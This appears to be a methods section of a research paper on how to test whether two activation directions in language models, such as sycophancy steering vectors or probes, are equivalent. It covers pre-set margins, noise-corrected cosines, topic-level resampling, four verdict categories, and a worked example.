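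Luo and colleagues applied such a test to behaviour. Steering a model against sycophancy shouldn't make it contradict users who are right, so they decided in advance that the rate of correct replies to such users must not fall by .10 or more. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rate rose by .031 according to human raters. The model passed because the 99% lower bound on that change, −.063, was above −.10.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just below its lower end. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) adds that researchers should justify the margin on practical grounds.

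### Justifying a margin

#### The steering effect retained

Suppose behaviour changes in proportion to the push, and only the component along the original direction matters. A second direction of the same length then has c times the original's effect. A team willing to lose a fifth of the effect would set m = .80. If the team matches side effects instead of lengths, as Sadeghi and Becker do, it must multiply c by the ratio of the two strengths.

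Both assumptions can fail. For truthfulness in Llama, Sadeghi and Becker predicted that a direction near the best probe would have 38% of the mean difference's effect, but it had 21%. In Gemma, the effect was about twice the prediction. They attribute this to a large component of the mean difference that neither detects nor steers truthfulness but lowers every cosine with the mean difference.

A measured curve for the same model and behaviour is a better basis for the margin. On Luo and colleagues' curve, a cosine of about .49 was enough to keep 85% of the steering effect. But a margin of .49 would support only a claim about steering, since directions 60 degrees apart are too far apart to count as the same direction.

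Regulators make a similar choice when they require a new drug to preserve some fraction of an older drug's effect. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective and probably often poorly understood.

#### The loss in a probe's transfer

For probes, c should be the covariance-weighted cosine, with the covariance taken within the groups. If A is the AUROC of the best linear probe on the target data, a second probe has an AUROC of

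Φ(c · Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = .97, a team that needs at least .95 should set m = .87, and one that can accept .93 should set m = .78. The formula assumes that scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread.

It also assumes that someone resets the probe's alarm threshold. In a simulation by Varshney, shifting every score by a constant left the AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from .735 to .550.

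#### The gap to the nearest different behaviour

A researcher with no particular use in mind can set the margin halfway between the similarity of repeat extractions and that of the nearest different behaviour. This works only if there is a gap between the two, and in Kuli's speech model only sadness had a wide one. The steering results followed the same pattern. An emotion classifier gave speech steered towards sadness a higher sadness score than real sad recordings, but it rated speech steered towards anger or surprise as mainly happy.

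This approach assumes that the researcher has included the behaviour nearest to the one being studied. Adding annoyance to a study of anger, for example, could raise the margin considerably. The repeat extractions and the comparisons also need equal sample sizes, and neither should share speakers or topics.

### Four verdicts

Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the 90% interval for c. Let b be a similarity that directions for different behaviours rarely exceed, such as the 95th percentile of their cosines divided by the reliability ceiling.

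| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Same within the margin | L is above both m and b |
| Related but distinct | L is above b and U is below m |
| Different | U is below both m and b |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

Two directions count as "different" if they are no more alike than directions for different behaviours can be. Such directions may be far from perpendicular. If U is below m but the interval contains b, the verdict is undetermined. The result still shows that the directions are not the same, though it leaves open whether they are related.

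The verdict is also undetermined if either direction's repeatability is indistinguishable from zero, because c then can't be usefully estimated. Li and Ni regard choosing not to correct a correlation as a legitimate result, and the same should hold for a cosine.

### A worked decision

Two teams have each extracted a sycophancy direction from 200 pairs of replies, using different datasets but the same layer of a model of width 4,096. A third team wants to steer with the second direction instead of the first and can accept losing a fifth of the effect, so it sets m = .80 before comparing the two directions.

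The split-half agreements are .80 and .70, which correspond to .89 and .82 for the full samples and give a ceiling of .86. Directions for other behaviours, extracted the same way, have cosines with a 95th percentile of .35. Dividing .35 by the ceiling gives b = .41, if those directions are about as repeatable as the two being compared.

If two comparisons gave cosines of .62 and .78, a raw cut-off of .85, borrowed from factor analysis, would reject both. It would also reject nearly half of all perfect matches, because two estimates of the same direction would have an average cosine of only .86. A test against random directions would accept both results, since they are 40 and 50 standard deviations above zero. Both also exceed the baseline for other behaviours.

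After correcting for noise, the cosine of .62 is 72% of the ceiling and the cosine of .78 is 91%, so only the second is above the margin. Whether that is enough for a verdict depends on the intervals.

#### Resampling topics

Replies about the same topic have more in common than replies about different topics, so twenty replies on one topic contain less information than twenty on separate topics. If a share ρ of the variance lies between topics and each topic has k examples, an interval that treats the examples as independent is too narrow by a factor of about

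√(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models using 1,200 comparisons of research proposals. The comparisons come in groups of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27%, which corresponds to a within-group correlation (ρ) of about .05 to .12.

In the worked case, suppose that ρ is .3 and that treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of ±.05 for c. The verdicts then depend on how the 200 pairs are divided into topics:

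| | Observed cosine .62 | Observed cosine .78 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of c | .72 | .91 |
| Pairs treated as independent | .67–.77: related but distinct | .86–.96: same |
| 50 topics with 4 pairs each | .66–.79: related but distinct | .84–.98: same |
| 10 topics with 20 pairs each | .60–.85: undetermined | .78–1.04: undetermined |

With only ten topics, treating the pairs as independent would produce two firm verdicts that the data don't support. At 20 pairs per topic, confirming the match would take about 14 topics, and ruling out the weaker one would take about 30. The upper end can exceed 1, as it does here at 1.04, because the ceiling is an estimate.

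Lakens also gives a test for correlations, but if we treated the 4,096 coordinates as independent items, the interval for the raw cosine would be .77 to .79, which is far too narrow.

#### Computing the interval

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways to resample grouped texts. The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and keeps every text in them. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each drawn group, which gives more conservative intervals.

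With either method, a resampled direction contains the error of the original sample plus a new error of about the same size, so its cosines are too low. In the worked case, an observed cosine of .78 would average about .68 over the resamples. A topic drawn twice can also end up in both halves of a split, which makes the direction look more repeatable than it is.

Leaving out one topic at a time, as Said and colleagues did, avoids both problems. With T topics, the researcher recomputes the cosine and the ceiling without topic i to get an estimate cᵢ. The squared standard error is

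SE² = ((T − 1)/T) Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average of the cᵢ. If the two datasets cover separate topics, the researcher does this for each and adds the two results. The 90% interval is the full-sample estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or slightly more with few topics.

Persona vectors usually come from several prompts crossed with several questions, and the prompts and the questions are both samples. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) resamples secret words, contexts and prompts together in a similar design. The standard persona procedure has only five pairs of prompts, though, which is too few for a reliable interval. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had only three or four sentence templates, so it reports intervals from resampling items as well as intervals from resampling templates.

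#### Using the actual vector

The analysis above applies to the directions that unlimited data would give, but a team that steers with the second vector also adds that vector's estimation error to the activations. Under the linear approximation, the second vector would have .78/.89 = 88% of the first vector's effect, or 70% if the observed cosine were .62. Accounting for this error probably wouldn't change the verdicts here, but it might if the second vector were noisier.

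### When the directions come from different models

When the two directions come from different models, the ceiling also has to include errors in the map between the models. Suppose directions for several held-out concepts, after correction for their own noise, have an average cosine of .75 with their counterparts in the other model. The ceiling in the worked case would then fall from .86 to .64, and an observed cosine of .62 would be 97% of it. This assumes the map is as accurate for sycophancy as for the other concepts. The researcher also has to pass the baseline directions through the map, and refit the map on different anchor texts when computing the interval.

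When the map between two models' activations fits poorly, a verdict of "different" is hard to justify. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They conclude that for every pair of models, they can't rule out that the two share at least one of the probe and steering directions.

Probing and steering need separate margins and may get separate verdicts. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes all kept most of their performance, but the transferred steering directions kept from 44% to 93% of the target direction's effect.

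Each pair of models should have its own verdict, because an average can hide a disagreement. Li and Ni show this for model rankings on a science test. When the prompt contained no examples, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B, but with two examples Qwen was ahead by 16.6 points. The average of the two settings shows only Qwen's lead.

### What to report

A reader can check a verdict if the researcher reports:

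- the intended use, the margin and when the researcher fixed it
- the model, layer, token position and extraction method
- the number of examples and topics behind each direction
- each direction's split-half agreement, and what the researcher kept together when splitting
- the raw cosine, the ceiling and the corrected value
- the baseline directions and the 95th percentile of their cosines
- the interval and the unit of resampling
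- for different models, the anchor texts and the results for held-out concepts
- the effects of both directions at matched strength on held-out prompts

### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

One could object that a margin of .80 is no better founded than a cut-off of .85. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, describe their thresholds of .8 and .5 as round values. Psychologists seldom justify their margins either. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review in which only 23 of 122 equivalence studies justified their margin.

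The choice of margin can change the verdict. In the worked case, a margin halfway between b and a perfect match would be .70 instead of .80. With 50 topics, the cosine of .78 would still count as the same, but the interval for the cosine of .62 would contain the new margin, so its verdict would change from "related but distinct" to "undetermined".

Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical margin use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. For activation directions, the teams with the least data would then get the loosest margins.

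Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would drop the fixed margin and report the tightest bound that the data support. For the cosine of .78 with 50 topics, the team would report that c is above .84, and readers could decide whether that meets their needs. One critic objected that an exact repeat of the study would confirm such a bound only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound still gives a guarantee people can use in decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) more cautiously treats such bounds only as statements of which effects the data exclude, and calls a result inconclusive when the bound is too wide.

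L is worth reporting whatever the margin, but someone still has to decide whether .84 is enough. EMA's older guidance says that no rule can cover every clinical situation and that each margin needs its own justification. The intended replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), is still a draft. According to Koobs and Koning, it keeps fixed margins as the standard.

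The stronger reply to the sceptic is that a margin tied to a stated use can be tested. A margin of .80 for steering implies that any direction with c above .80 will keep at least 80% of the effect. The team can steer with both directions on held-out prompts and measure how much of the effect is kept. If a direction with c = .91 keeps only 60%, the margin was too low or the linear approximation failed. If one with c = .72 keeps 90%, the margin was stricter than this use required.
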